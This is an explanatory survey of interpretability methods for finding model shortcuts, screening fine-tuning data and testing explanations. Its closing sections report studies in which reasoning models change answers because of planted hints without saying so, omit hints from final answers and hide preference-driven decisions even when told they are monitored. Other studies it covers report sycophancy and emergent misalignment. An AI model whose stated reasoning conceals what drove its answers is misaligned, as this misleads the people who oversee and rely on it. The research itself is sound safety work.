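Nobody has measured how often explanations miss shortcuts that arise by accident. Researchers study shortcuts they plant themselves, and they tend to choose ones that are easy to add to a picture. The miss rates in these studies are therefore at best a rough guide to how often explanations would miss a shortcut in an ordinary model.

Suppose, as an invented example, that 20 of 100 models rely on a shortcut, and a user finds the maps suspicious for 12 of those 20 and for 24 of the 80 sound models. Of the 64 models with clean maps, 8 (12.5%) rely on a shortcut. Of the 36 with suspicious maps, 12 (33%) do. A clean map lowers the estimated chance of a shortcut from 20% to 12.5%, which is far from ruling one out, and two thirds of the models with suspicious maps are sound.

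Maps that show no shortcut are more reassuring if the method has already found a similar shortcut in a similar model. Zhou and colleagues recommend a "dry run", in which developers train a model that must use a known feature and check that their method highlights it. If the method highlights a hospital tag that the test model was trained to use, clean maps of tagged X-rays are reasonable evidence that the real model does not rely on the tag. They are weak evidence against a shortcut based on blur, overall brightness or something missing from the picture.

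For a visible cue, Adebayo and colleagues advise computing the maps on pictures that contain it, for the class it is thought to favour. Models that do not rely on the cue can also produce maps that highlight it, so the user should follow up a suspicious map with an experiment, removing the cue from some pictures, adding it to others and counting how many predictions change.

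## Deciding which further data and tests a model needs

An explanation may suggest that a model relies on a hospital tag or a patch of snow. The developer then has to check whether this is true on the inputs that matter, and decide whether to collect more examples, change the labels, change the training or leave the model as it is.

### From a suspected rule to a test

A developer can turn a suspicion into a decision in four steps:

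1. State the suspected rule precisely enough to apply it to a new input. "The model uses the background" is too vague, but "the model answers *cow* when the animal stands on grass" will do.
2. Work out which inputs the rule would get wrong, such as cows on beaches and camels on lawns.
3. Build a test set from those inputs, and add similar ones on which the suspected rule and the intended rule agree.
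4. Run the model on both parts of the test set and choose a remedy.

Such a test can be very small. Suppose the model would get 90% of the beach and lawn pictures right if it followed the intended rule, and none if it followed the suspected one. Ten pictures are enough to tell which rule it follows, because a model following the intended rule would get all ten wrong only about once in ten billion tests. If only one ordinary test picture in a thousand is of this kind, the developer would need about 10,000 ordinary pictures to get ten of them.

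The pictures on which the two rules agree serve as a control. A model might fail on cows on beaches because the pictures are blurred or strange, but then it should also do badly on equally strange pictures of cows on grass. If it fails only where the rules disagree, the suspected rule is the likely cause. If it does well on both sets of pictures, it probably does not depend on that rule, though it may depend on another rule nobody has guessed. If the score is in between, the developer should usually split the results by type of case, because a model can follow a shortcut in some situations and not in others.

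### Matching the remedy to the fault

The right remedy depends on why the model learned the wrong rule.

| Fault | Remedy | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The data lack a kind of case | Collect examples of it | No recorded heart rates between 40 and 120 |
| Two things nearly always occur together | Add examples in which they occur apart | Waterbirds on water |
| The data omit something that affects the outcome | Record it, or get evidence from elsewhere | The intensive treatment behind the asthma rule |
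| The label is wrong | Replace or correct it | Cost standing in for health need |

A developer can often narrow down the fault by counting the training examples that contradict the suspected rule. If there are few, adding more may help. If the data contain plenty of relevant examples and these still support the rule, the problem is probably in the labels or in something the data omit. Collecting more records from the same source would then only make the model fit the wrong rule more precisely.

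Individual labels can also be wrong, and attribution maps are poor at showing this. A better method is to measure each training example's influence, which is how much it changed the model's error on a test example. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) describes work that used influence to find mislabelled examples and improved a model by removing the examples with the most harmful influence.

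*Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues, 2020) drew on interviews with roughly fifty people from about thirty organisations, and repairs like these were among the main reasons they gave for wanting explanations. Data scientists who did not yet use explanation tools hoped to learn where their models did badly, which inputs they could drop and what further data to gather. In organisations that already used explanations, the engineers who built the models were usually the ones who read them, and they did so to debug the models. People affected by the models' decisions seldom saw any explanations.

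One organisation could already measure how far each input had drifted since training, and wanted to compare this with how much each input influenced the model, because the effect of drift depends on both. In a linear model, for example, a change in an input's average moves the average score by that change times the input's weight. An input that drifts by 2 units with a weight of 0.01 moves the average score by 0.02, while one that drifts by 0.3 with a weight of 1.5 moves it by 0.45, so the developer should look at the second input first.

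*Human Factors in Model Interpretability*, a study of 22 practitioners at 20 companies, found that much of this work is collaborative. The people who build a model, those who look for faults in it and those who use it compare their ideas of how it works, and explanations also help them trust one another. Both studies recruited largely through existing contacts and memberships, so they show what some practitioners wanted but not how common each use was.

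### A dataset that models could solve from one sentence

Work on natural language inference shows how a suspected rule can lead to a test and then to new data. A model reads two sentences, called the premise and the hypothesis, and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. Researchers considered this a demanding test of language understanding because the answer should depend on how the two sentences relate.

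In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) trained a model on the hypothesis alone, without the premise. On SNLI, which has about 550,000 sentence pairs, it got 69.00% right, compared with 34.28% for always giving the most common answer. It beat the most common answer on six of the ten datasets they tried, and on one of those six it also beat the best reported result using both sentences.

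The way people had made SNLI helps to explain this. Online workers read a photograph's caption and wrote one hypothesis for each of the three labels, and they tended to use different words for different labels. Poliak and colleagues measured this with

$$p(l \mid w) = \frac{\text{count}(w,l)}{\text{count}(w)},$$

the share of hypotheses containing the word $w$ that have the label $l$. With three equally common labels, an uninformative word would score about one third for each. A word that scores close to 1 for some label gives the answer away without the premise. "Not", for instance, is common in contradictions.

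This shows that the data contain a shortcut, but not that a model trained on both sentences uses it. Researchers took several years to separate these two claims.

### Rules based on shared words

In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) suspected that models relied on different shortcuts, which use both sentences but only superficially. They stated three rules and counted how many examples in MNLI, another large inference dataset, supported or contradicted each one. The rules overlap, so the larger counts include the smaller ones.

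| The premise implies any hypothesis that is... | Wrong answer it would give | Supporting | Contradicting |
|---|---|---|---|
| made up of its words | "The doctor was paid by the actor" implies "The doctor paid the actor" | 2,158 | 261 |
| an unbroken run of its words | "The doctor near the actor danced" implies "The actor danced" | 1,274 | 72 |
| a complete grammatical part of it | "If the artist slept, the actor ran" implies "The artist slept" | 1,004 | 58 |

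Of MNLI's 392,702 training examples, 261 contradict the first rule. If the held-out data have the same mix, a model that always followed the rule where it applied, and was otherwise perfect, would lose less than 0.07 percentage points of accuracy. The 261 examples are also weaker evidence against the rule than they seem. In 133 of them, the premise contains a negation and the hypothesis does not, so a model could handle them with a second shortcut about negation and keep the first rule.

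McCoy and colleagues built a test set called HANS, with 10,000 sentence pairs for each rule. Each rule gives the right answer for half of its pairs and the wrong one for the rest. They tested four models trained on MNLI, including BERT, which scored 84% on MNLI's own test. All four were nearly perfect on the pairs where the rules were right, but most of their scores on the other pairs were below 10%, when guessing would give 50%.

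HANS is harder than MNLI for people too. Online participants averaged 76% on HANS, and three linguists averaged 97%. But the online participants did about equally well on both halves of HANS, so difficulty alone cannot explain why the models failed on only one half.

The cause might have been the models' design or their training data. BERT got every example wrong when the two sentences swapped subject and object, as in "The doctor saw the lawyer" and "The lawyer saw the doctor". Yet earlier grammar tests had indicated that BERT can tell subjects from objects. This suggests that BERT had the information it needed, but that training on MNLI did little to make it use that information here.

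McCoy and colleagues tested this explanation by adding 30,000 new examples like those in HANS, about 8% of the size of the training set. The retrained models generally did very well on HANS. The main exception was a model that ignores word order, so it could not learn distinctions that depend on it. More data was the wrong fix for that model, and its score on MNLI fell from 72.4% to 66.0%. BERT's MNLI score rose slightly, from 84.1% to 84.4%.

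New examples can also teach a new shortcut. In one experiment, the researchers left out passive sentences where the hypothesis does follow but kept many where it does not. BERT then got every example of the missing kind wrong, probably because it had learned that a passive premise never implies the hypothesis. When a developer adds examples to break one correlation, those examples need to be checked as carefully as the original data. Adding examples did also improve BERT's results on an outside set of sentences about comparisons, greatly on the short ones and modestly on the long ones.

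McCoy and colleagues worked out their rules from the training data and from how different models process sentences, not from an explanation of a trained model. Their success therefore supports the test and the remedy, but not the use of interpretability to find the rule. Lee and colleagues hope that interpretability will take over that step, but they judge that none of the four common families of methods they assessed yet produces claims that are falsifiable, reproducible and predictive.

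### Models that could ignore the premise

The one-sentence results led some researchers to dismiss high scores on these datasets as shortcut learning. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) tested that conclusion in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*. They chose examples that a one-sentence model or a simple word-matching model got right, since these were likely to contain a shortcut. They then edited only the premise, so that the correct label changed. A model that reads only the hypothesis must give the same answer before and after the edit, so it cannot be right both times.

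The test used 600 edited examples, half from SNLI and half from a related task in which a new sentence makes a conclusion more or less likely. A RoBERTa model trained on full SNLI examples got 73% of the edited SNLI examples right on average, compared with 91% on the ordinary test. On the related task it got about 75%. A word-matching model got 16% on the edited SNLI examples and 24% on the related task. The RoBERTa model was clearly using the premise, but given the drop from 91%, it may also have relied somewhat on the hypothesis.

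The model did worse than its average on one kind of edit. Srikanth and Rudinger describe its accuracy as consistently above 70%, but it got only 42% right when the edit turned a hypothesis that might be true into one that the premise implies. Each kind of edit had only fifty examples, so the figure is rough, but it suggests testing more edits of this kind next.

*Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) extended the method to more tasks and datasets, and to models that learn from examples in the prompt. It found that models trained on full inputs may still rely on only part of the input, depending on the task and the data. A high score from a model given only one of the sentences is therefore a reason to run the edited-premise test, but developers cannot predict the test's result from that score.

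Some researchers change the training method instead of the data. In product-of-experts training, the developer multiplies the main model's predictions by those of a model that sees only one sentence. The main model then gains little by learning what the one-sentence model already gets right. After training, the developer uses the main model alone. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) applies this method to the shortcut that Poliak and colleagues measured eight years earlier.

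### How much an explanation is worth

Each of these tests costs time, and so does producing an explanation in the first place. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, propose valuing an explanation by how much it improves a decision. The method needs a list of possible actions $a$, a list of possible states of the world $s$, and a utility $u(a,s)$ for each combination. Without an explanation, the best a decision-maker can expect is

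$$R_\varnothing = \max_a \mathbb{E}\left[u(a,s)\right].$$

With an explanation $z$, the decision-maker can choose a different action for each thing the explanation might show, and can expect

$$R_Z = \mathbb{E}_z\left[\max_a \mathbb{E}\left[u(a,s) \mid z\right]\right].$$

The explanation's value on its own is $R_Z - R_\varnothing$.

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that a model relies on a shortcut. Deploying the model gains 30 if it is sound and loses 100 if it relies on the shortcut, while holding it back gains nothing. Without further information, deploying has an expected value of $0.8 \times 30 - 0.2 \times 100 = 4$, so the developer should deploy.

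Now suppose an explanation flags 60% of faulty models and 10% of sound ones.

| | Chance | Chance the model is faulty | Value of deploying | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 20% | 60% | −48 | Hold back |
| Not flagged | 80% | 10% | 17 | Deploy |

The expected value is now $0.8 \times 17 = 13.6$, so the explanation adds 9.6. A perfect check would let the developer deploy every sound model and no faulty one, for an expected value of 24. Although the explanation misses four in ten faulty models, it adds nearly half as much value as a perfect check would.

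The same explanation can be worth much less if the prior chance of a shortcut is lower or higher. At 5%, it adds only 0.15, because the developer would usually be right to deploy without it. At 50%, it adds nothing, because even an unflagged model would be too risky to deploy, so the explanation never changes the decision.

This calculation can also show when to run a further test. In the original example, a perfect follow-up test is worth 12 for a flagged model, because it would save the 40% of flagged models that are sound. It is worth 10 for an unflagged model, because it would catch the 10% of unflagged models that are faulty. If the test costs 11, it is worth running only on flagged models.

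Guo and colleagues also proved that an explanation computed from an input and its prediction does not help an ideal decision-maker who already has both. Such explanations can help people only because people cannot extract all the information in the input. The proof does not seem to cover audits of the model itself, because two models can give the same answer for different reasons, and an explanation that uses their internals may distinguish them.

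People making real decisions may also fail to use a good explanation, or may benefit from a bad one. Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which people judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive. Heat maps over the words raised accuracy by 10 percentage points, but random heat maps raised it by 7, so most of the improvement may have had little to do with what the maps showed.

In another test, a language model standing in for a person used features from a sparse autoencoder to judge whether another model had been trained on toxic comments. Three features contained nearly all the useful information, but the judge's accuracy rose by only 2 percentage points with three features and 4 with five. The main obstacle was the judge's limited ability to use the features.

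### Screening training data before fine-tuning

In the inference studies, researchers trained a model, found a fault and then changed the data. Some newer methods use a model's activations to examine data before it is used for training. These methods are most useful for fine-tuning, in which a developer continues training an existing model on a smaller, more specialised dataset. Fine-tuning on narrowly flawed data, such as insecure computer code, can make a language model misbehave in unrelated conversations. This effect, known as emergent misalignment, may be hard to predict from reading the data.

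Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and other researchers introduced persona vectors in 2025 as one way to anticipate such changes. A persona vector is a direction in a model's activations that corresponds to a character trait, such as sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. A simple way to find one is to average the activations over responses that show the trait and subtract the average over responses that do not.

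The method then gives each training example a score, called the projection difference:

$$\text{score}(x,y) = v^\top\left[a(x,y) - a(x,y')\right].$$

Here $v$ is the persona vector, $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the response in the training data, $y'$ is the response the model would give before training, and $a(x,y)$ is the activations for a prompt and response. Suppose a training response measures 3 along the sycophancy direction. If the model's own response measures 2.8, the score is only 0.2, because the model is already about as sycophantic as the training response. If its own response measures −1, the score is 4, and training on the example is likely to make the model more sycophantic.

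*Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) compared the projection difference with influence functions, which estimate how the model's behaviour would change if one training example counted slightly more. It also tested a "vector filter", which uses only the training response and skips the comparison with the model's own response. Scoring 1,000 examples took 57 seconds with the vector filter, 142 seconds with the projection difference and 1,161 seconds with influence functions, not counting a compute-intensive calculation that influence functions need beforehand.

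The researchers mixed equal parts good and bad examples in four datasets, which covered extreme opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code and wrong answers to maths problems. They ranked the examples by each method, removed the highest-ranked ones and retrained the model. This substantially reduced an "evil" trait, as rated by another language model, while training on only the highest-ranked examples increased it. For insecure code, training on the whole dataset gave an "evil" score of about 1 out of 100, and training on only the highest-ranked examples gave a score about ten times higher.

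The fast methods worked best when the training data resembled the situations where the researchers measured the trait. On the maths problems, the vector filter sometimes failed completely to find the harmful examples, and the projection difference was less reliable than the influence methods. A wrong answer does not look malicious to a reader, so developers probably need the most help with data like this.

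Kowal and colleagues also fine-tuned a model on real conversations from a public dataset. Training on all of them raised the model's instruction-following score from 38 to 67 and its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3. Training on only the 5% that the vector filter rated safest gave the same instruction-following score and an evil score of 0.8. The lower evil score may be partly due to training on less data, because the evil score rose with the amount of data used.

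Computing a projection difference is slow mainly because the model has to generate its own response to every prompt. *DataShield* (2026) skips this step and uses the activation at the prompt's last token instead. In two models, fine-tuning on the 1,000 examples it rated riskiest made attempts to get harmful answers succeed much more often, while fine-tuning on the 1,000 it rated safest preserved the models' safety.

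*Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tries to predict misbehaviour without access to the activations. A language model reads samples of the training data and rates how strongly and how broadly they encourage bad behaviour. A simple statistical model combines these ratings with how often each kind of misbehaviour appeared after earlier training runs and how often the target model already shows it. The forecasts reached an AUC of 0.801 on datasets and stronger models that the researchers had held back, compared with 0.48 to 0.65 for leading language models that only read a sample and gave a probability.

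Forecasting was easier than repairing the data. Chen and colleagues removed the examples that their system flagged in a set of ordinary conversations. Models trained on the remaining examples chose fewer bad answers in multiple-choice tests, but the results were mixed when compared with removing the same number of examples at random. The researchers could not establish a clear benefit in open-ended conversations. Their training sets were also small, at about 1,000 examples each.

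Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, screened preference data, which consist of pairs of responses with one marked as better. They used a sparse autoencoder to find groups of features that appeared more often in the preferred responses, and predicted that training would make those features more common in the model's responses. The predictions accounted for 90% of the variation in the changes they later measured, but only 58% when they predicted changes for particular kinds of prompt, perhaps because some kinds made up only about 0.1% of the data.

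The researchers found that a widely used public dataset contained many examples that reward answering unsafe requests, and the model's safety score did fall after training on it. Finding such examples before training is useful. But the 90% figure comes from prompts in the same dataset and from the same features that the researchers used to make the prediction, so it is weak evidence of how the model behaves on other kinds of prompt.

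### Changing what a model learns from the same data

Sometimes a developer knows what is wrong with the data but cannot get better examples. Casademunt and other researchers proposed concept ablation fine-tuning for this situation in 2025. The developer first uses an interpretability method to find a direction $v$ in the activations that represents the unwanted concept. During fine-tuning, the method removes that direction from the activations $h$. If $v$ has length 1, the new activations are

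$$h' = h - (v^\top h)\,v.$$

The part of $h$ along $v$ at that point in the network no longer affects the output, so training cannot reduce the loss by making the model use that part more. The model has to fit the examples in another way.

The method needs a direction that represents the unwanted concept and little else. If the task also depends on that direction, removing it will make the task harder to learn. In the skin-lesion network, for example, removing the connections used to recognise coloured patches also made it worse at recognising cancer. If the concept is also present along other directions, the model may still learn to use the concept.

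Bhalla and colleagues tested several related methods that adjust how much training rewards a concept. One steers the activations towards the unwanted trait during training. The steering already produces the trait, so training should do little to build it into the weights. When the developer stops steering after training, the trait should mostly disappear. Inoculation prompting achieves something similar by asking for the trait in the prompt during training and leaving the request out afterwards. A third method lowers the training reward when a response shows the trait.

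To compare the methods, the researchers altered 5% of the training data to teach a model five unwanted traits, one at a time. One version of the model brought up goblins in about half of its responses to one set of prompts. Steering, inoculation prompting and the reward penalty all substantially reduced the traits. Removing individual words from the training signal was less reliable for diffuse traits such as overconfidence, but it worked well in a separate experiment on formatting habits such as bold type and emoji.

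In the main comparison, however, the researchers had planted the traits themselves and found the directions using examples written to show those traits. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that nearly all demonstrations linking changes in a model's internals to changes in its behaviour are retrospective in this sense. A developer who does not yet know which trait to look for would have to start by screening the data, and the methods for doing so are least reliable for rare or unfamiliar problems.

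## Finding the reasons behind a single decision

Screening data and retraining change how a model behaves in general. People also want to know why it produced a particular output, such as a low risk score, a rejected loan application or an incorrect explanation of some code. That question can have several correct answers, and which one is useful depends on who is asking.

### Three meanings of "reason"

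When the pneumonia model predicts an 8.9% risk of death for a patient with asthma, the reason for that prediction can mean three things. The first is the cause in the input, here the asthma entry, without which the prediction would be about 10.9%. The second is the computation, in which the model adds −0.22 for asthma to the contributions of the other inputs and converts the total into a probability. The third is a justification, meaning a fact that would make it right to treat the patient as low-risk. There is no such fact here, because asthmatics did well under intensive treatment and the model is supposed to help decide who can go without it. A doctor who knew the cause and the computation exactly could therefore still be wrong to send the patient home.

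A rejected loan applicant who wants a better result next time needs to know what in the input caused the rejection. An engineer repairing a model often also needs to know how the model computed its output, to avoid removing parts that the real task also depends on. A doctor deciding whether to follow a model's recommendation needs a justification for it, as does anyone hearing an appeal against a decision. An auditor looking for discrimination needs to know what in the input caused a decision, but changing a single input may not reveal this. For example, changing a patient's recorded race would not have affected the hospital cost model, because race was not one of its inputs.

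### Testing a reason by prediction

Researchers can test a claimed cause by using it to predict what the model will do when they edit the input. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, apply this test to explanations that language models write. They use the term counterfactual simulatability for how well an explanation lets a person predict the model's answers to related inputs. If a model answers yes to "Can eagles fly?" and explains that all birds can fly, a reader will expect it to say yes to "Can penguins fly?" If the model says no, its explanation has misled the reader about the model, even though that answer is correct.

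To score an explanation, they collect related questions and keep the set $C^*$ of those that a reader can answer from the explanation. If $h(x')$ is the answer the reader expects to question $x'$ and $o(x')$ is the model's actual answer, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{1}{|C^*|}\sum_{x' \in C^*} \mathbf{1}\left[h(x') = o(x')\right].$$

They also measure generality, which is one minus the average similarity between the questions in $C^*$. An explanation that covers only near-copies of the original question has low generality.

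GPT-4 answered that a bacon sandwich is hard to get in Casablanca, because Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where people do not commonly eat pork. A reader would expect the same answer about pork belly, but GPT-4 answered that pork belly is not hard to find there. Precision, the share of such expectations that match the model's actual answers, was about 80% on yes-or-no questions, where guessing would give 50%. Precision did not correlate with how plausible people found the explanations, so training models to write explanations that people like may not make them more accurate. When the researchers made a model justify answers it had not chosen, precision fell from 83.4% to 38.2%, which shows that the measure can detect bad explanations.

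A reader can often guess a model's answer without any explanation. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, therefore measure how much of the remaining error an explanation removes:

$$\text{gain} = \frac{A_{\text{with}} - A_{\text{without}}}{1 - A_{\text{without}}},$$

where $A$ is the accuracy of the predictions with or without the explanation. If the explanation raises accuracy from 80% to 86%, the gain is 30%.

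In one study, researchers asked 18 language models questions such as whether a described patient has heart disease. Five predictor models then guessed each model's answer about a similar case from the same data that differed in at most two details. Explanations of the original answers helped the predictors for all 18 models, with gains of 11% to 37%. However, 5% to 15% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer.

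Mayne and colleagues also replaced each explanation with one written by a model from another family that had given the same answer. This lowered the gain by only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. For the GPT-5 models, the gain was 35.9% with their own explanations and 31.7% with the replacements. The models may have some self-knowledge that an outsider lacks, but most of the benefit came from having any sensible explanation of the answer.

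Explanations based on a model's internals need the same kind of test. Lee and colleagues imagine a system that translates "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish as *El doctor perdió un estetoscopio*. Spanish requires a gender for "doctor," and the system chose the masculine. Researchers find a neuron that causes this choice. If every doctor in the training data is a man and every man is a doctor, a neuron that responds to doctors will be active on the same sentences as one that responds to men, so no amount of such data can show which kind the researchers found.

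Testing the network on sentences about a male nurse and a female doctor would show whether the neuron stands for men or for doctors. A neuron for men should respond only to the nurse, and a neuron for doctors only to the doctor. Lee and colleagues argue that a neuron for doctors would point to bias, while a neuron for men need not. But the original English sentence does not give the doctor's gender, so if the neuron stands for "male", an earlier part of the network must have supplied the gender, and could still have inferred it from the profession.

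### Finding causes that nobody planted

Most tests of explanations rely on planted causes. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, introduced a pipeline called CHIVE that finds odd behaviour in ordinary use and looks for its cause. They count only claims about behaviour that an experiment can test as explanations, and leave out the internal computation and the training data. The pipeline has four steps:

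1. It runs a target model on thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations, and collects 30 responses to each.
2. A second language model reads the responses, flags unexpected behaviour and writes a yes-or-no question for recognising it.
3. An agent edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways, collects new responses each time and measures how often the behaviour occurs.
4. A judge model scores how well these experiments support the agent's explanation.

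In one of the flagged behaviours, Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, made a mistake when explaining a 50-line animation script. The script contained a function, `randomNum(max, min)`, that picks a random whole number from 0 to max − 1 and then adds min. Given 10 and 2, it returns numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9. It made this mistake in 26 of 30 responses. When the agent changed only the parameter names, to "a" and "b", Gemma made the mistake in 1 of 30.

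The agent's other edits narrowed down the cause.

| Version of the prompt | Responses with the mistake |
|---|---|
| Original, with "max" and "min" | 87% |
| The function alone, without the rest of the script | 93% |
| A comment added to explain what the parameters do | 73% |
| Parameters named "upper" and "lower" | 57% |
| Gemma asked to look for bugs | 43% |
| Parameters named "range" and "offset" | 20% |
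| Parameters named "a" and "min" | 17% |
| Parameters named "max" and "offset" | 7% |
| Parameters named "a" and "b" | 3% |

Gemma usually traced the arithmetic correctly but then gave a range that contradicted it. The mistake was common only when both names suggested the limits of a range.

From each investigation, Karvonen and colleagues wrote up to four claims that a specific edit would change how often a behaviour occurred by at least 30 percentage points. They labelled a claim true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and left out those in between. With 30 responses per prompt, the difference between two rates has a standard error of up to 13 points, so leaving out the middle range keeps most of the sampling noise out of the labels. Renaming the parameters "a" and "b" gives a true claim, and adding the comment gives a false one. A claim about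 asking Gemma to look for bugs would be left out, because that edit lowered the rate by about 44 points. The agent's report nevertheless listed that result as evidence against a cause. Karvonen and colleagues warn that many of the agent's explanations are probably partly wrong, and they base the labels only on the measured changes.

### What the interpretability tools added

The researchers then tested whether tools that read a model's activations help predict these changes. Claude Opus 4.8 read a transcript and a claim, and estimated the probability that the claim was true. On 1,294 claims about Gemma, it reached an AUC of 0.814 from the transcript alone.

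None of the three tools improved on this. The AUC was 0.810 with an activation oracle, a model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. It was 0.808 with a natural-language autoencoder, which describes activations in words, and 0.812 with a sparse autoencoder. The tools also didn't help with a second target model, or when GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro made the predictions. With the natural-language autoencoder, Gemini's AUC fell from 0.793 to 0.654. Allowing more tool calls didn't help, and neither did having another Claude model spend a night improving the prompts.

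Karvonen and colleagues found that the natural-language autoencoder's output usually mentioned both the feature that the edit would change and the behaviour, but an explicit statement that one caused the other appeared for only 3 of 479 true claims (0.6%). Looser clues appeared for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones, but they added almost nothing to what the predictor could already infer from the transcript.

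Some of the autoencoder's descriptions were misleading. In one conversation, Gemma had to look up a streamer's goals on Twitch, a video site, but the user had not named a channel. Gemma used "xqc", which it had copied from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The descriptions mentioned famous streamers, and because xqc is one, the predictor attributed the choice to fame and predicted that changing the default would make no difference. But when the default was changed, Gemma stopped choosing "xqc". Without the descriptions, the predictor had leaned slightly towards the right answer, because the transcript showed where the name appeared.

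The same tools have helped auditors find behaviours that researchers planted by fine-tuning. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that such training leaves concepts in the activations that stand out because they are unrelated to the prompt. The cause of an ordinary mistake, however, is usually something in the prompt, so it does not stand out in the activations.

The researchers also doubt that people need these tools to suggest causes. They took four published cases in which a natural-language autoencoder had been used to identify the cause of some odd behaviour, and described only the behaviour to two older Claude models. The models named the same cause within three guesses in 60% to 100% of attempts.

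The test has limits, most of which Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge. Anyone who can edit the prompt can run the experiment instead of predicting its result, so the test is only a stand-in for cases where no clean experiment exists, such as determining whether a model behaved well because it suspected it was being evaluated. The predictor could read activations but not change them, since changing them would come close to running the experiment, and this ruled out ablations and other causal methods. Nobody knows the best achievable score, because some results may be impossible to predict. The pipeline also excluded behaviours that occurred in fewer than 30% of responses, so it would miss rare faults.

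### Training models to predict themselves

CHIVE's results proved more useful as training data. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on about 37,000 claims about its own behaviour, and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B on about 40,000. After one of its responses, the model had to say whether a particular edit would have changed that response. On claims from new investigations, both models improved substantially and came within 0.03 AUC of Claude Opus 4.8, including on prompts from a different source.

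The training also helped with a task it had not covered. Users described a personal dispute, gave their own opinion and asked for a verdict. The model had to say whether it would have answered differently without the opinion. Before training, Qwen3-8B always said yes, so it was right half the time. After training, it was right about 86% of the time. The larger model ranked the cases better than before but still said yes in only 11% of those where the opinion had changed its verdict.

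When the researchers trained a different model on the same claims about Qwen3-8B, it predicted Qwen3-8B's behaviour just as well as Qwen3-8B did. The same was true of Llama-3.1-8B. The models' success at predicting their own behaviour therefore does not show that they can observe their own workings. Both findings conflict with the small advantage that Mayne and colleagues found for a model's own explanations, perhaps because that study used simple cases from tables of data and did not train the models.

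Training models to explain their behaviour in their own words worked less well. The explanations helped weak predictor models but misled strong ones, because their confident, specific claims were often false.

### Whether written reasoning gives the real reasons

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This text can leave out whatever determined the answer, even though it reads like a record of the computation. Researchers test for such omissions by planting a hint in the question and checking whether the reasoning mentions it.

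In *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, Chua and Evans (2025) first found questions where a hint changed a model's answer. For example, a model correctly named the Mississippian culture as the temple-mound builders, but switched to the Hohokam when the question said that a Stanford professor preferred that answer. Another model then judged whether the first model's reasoning described the professor's influence, which required more than repeating the hint.

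DeepSeek-R1, which had learned to reason at length through reinforcement learning, described the professor's influence in 59% of such cases, compared with 7% for a DeepSeek model without that training. The results depended heavily on the hint. When models changed their answers after a user replied "I don't think that is right. Are you sure?", none gave the user's doubt as the reason in more than a few per cent of cases.

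Chua and Evans suggest that older training methods, which scored the reasoning as well as the answer, may have taught models to hide such influences. They asked GPT-4o to score responses as a training system might, and it gave higher scores to those that did not mention the hint. This evidence is indirect because they did not have the scoring models developers had used.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) extended the test to 12 open-weight models and 10,276 answers that a hint had changed. The models acknowledged the hint in their reasoning for 69.7% of these answers, with rates for individual models ranging from 39.7% to 89.9%. They acknowledged 35.5% of hints about an answer they had supposedly given earlier and 79.4% of hints presented as coming from a stolen answer key.

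These rates depend on what counts as acknowledging a hint. The figures above come from using a judge model to check whether the reasoning relied on the hint. A second method, which counted certain key phrases as acknowledgment and used three other judge models for the remaining cases, gave 82.6% overall. For the professor hint, the rate was 53.9% with the first method and 97.3% with the second. The reasoning apparently often mentioned the professor without giving the professor's opinion as the reason for the answer. The rates also depend on how the hints are worded. DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 74.8% of Young's hints but only 39% of the less explicit ones in an earlier study by Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025).

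Someone who sees only the final answer learns much less. Using a rough keyword count, Young found references to the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young describes this as suppression, but a model may leave the hint out because final answers are short.

Models that work as agents also pick up hints from emails and files. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models information about a user's preferences, such as political views. When an answer matched the preference, they checked whether the reasoning included an explicit decision to adapt to it. For all 15 models, such statements were less common when the information came from a tool than when the same text was in the user's message. They were also less common for all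 15 when the models had to infer the preference from raw material such as emails. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably make the statements more common.

Some of these matches may be coincidence. The researchers tested each scenario with each of two opposing preferences, and between 43% and 58% of answers matched the preference supplied. A model that ignored the preference but still took a side would match it about half the time. Part of the gap between tools and user messages could therefore arise because information from tools influenced the models less, rather than because the models hid their reasons.

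Reasoning that does not mention a hint can still be informative, and *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that it can be faithful. For instance, a professor's opinion might lead a model to look for arguments on one side, and those arguments might then produce the answer. *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering* (2026) provides some evidence for this. In reasoning that never mentioned a piece of misleading evidence, the probability of the wrong answer typically reached one half about a third of the way through. When the hint was a suggested answer, this happened about 70% of the way through, although the probability might rise late in any reasoning as the model settles on an answer.

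Models also give false reasons when nobody has planted a hint. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports signs that leading models settle on an answer because of how a question is phrased and then argue for it. For example, a model may answer yes to both "Is X greater than Y?" and "Is Y greater than X?"

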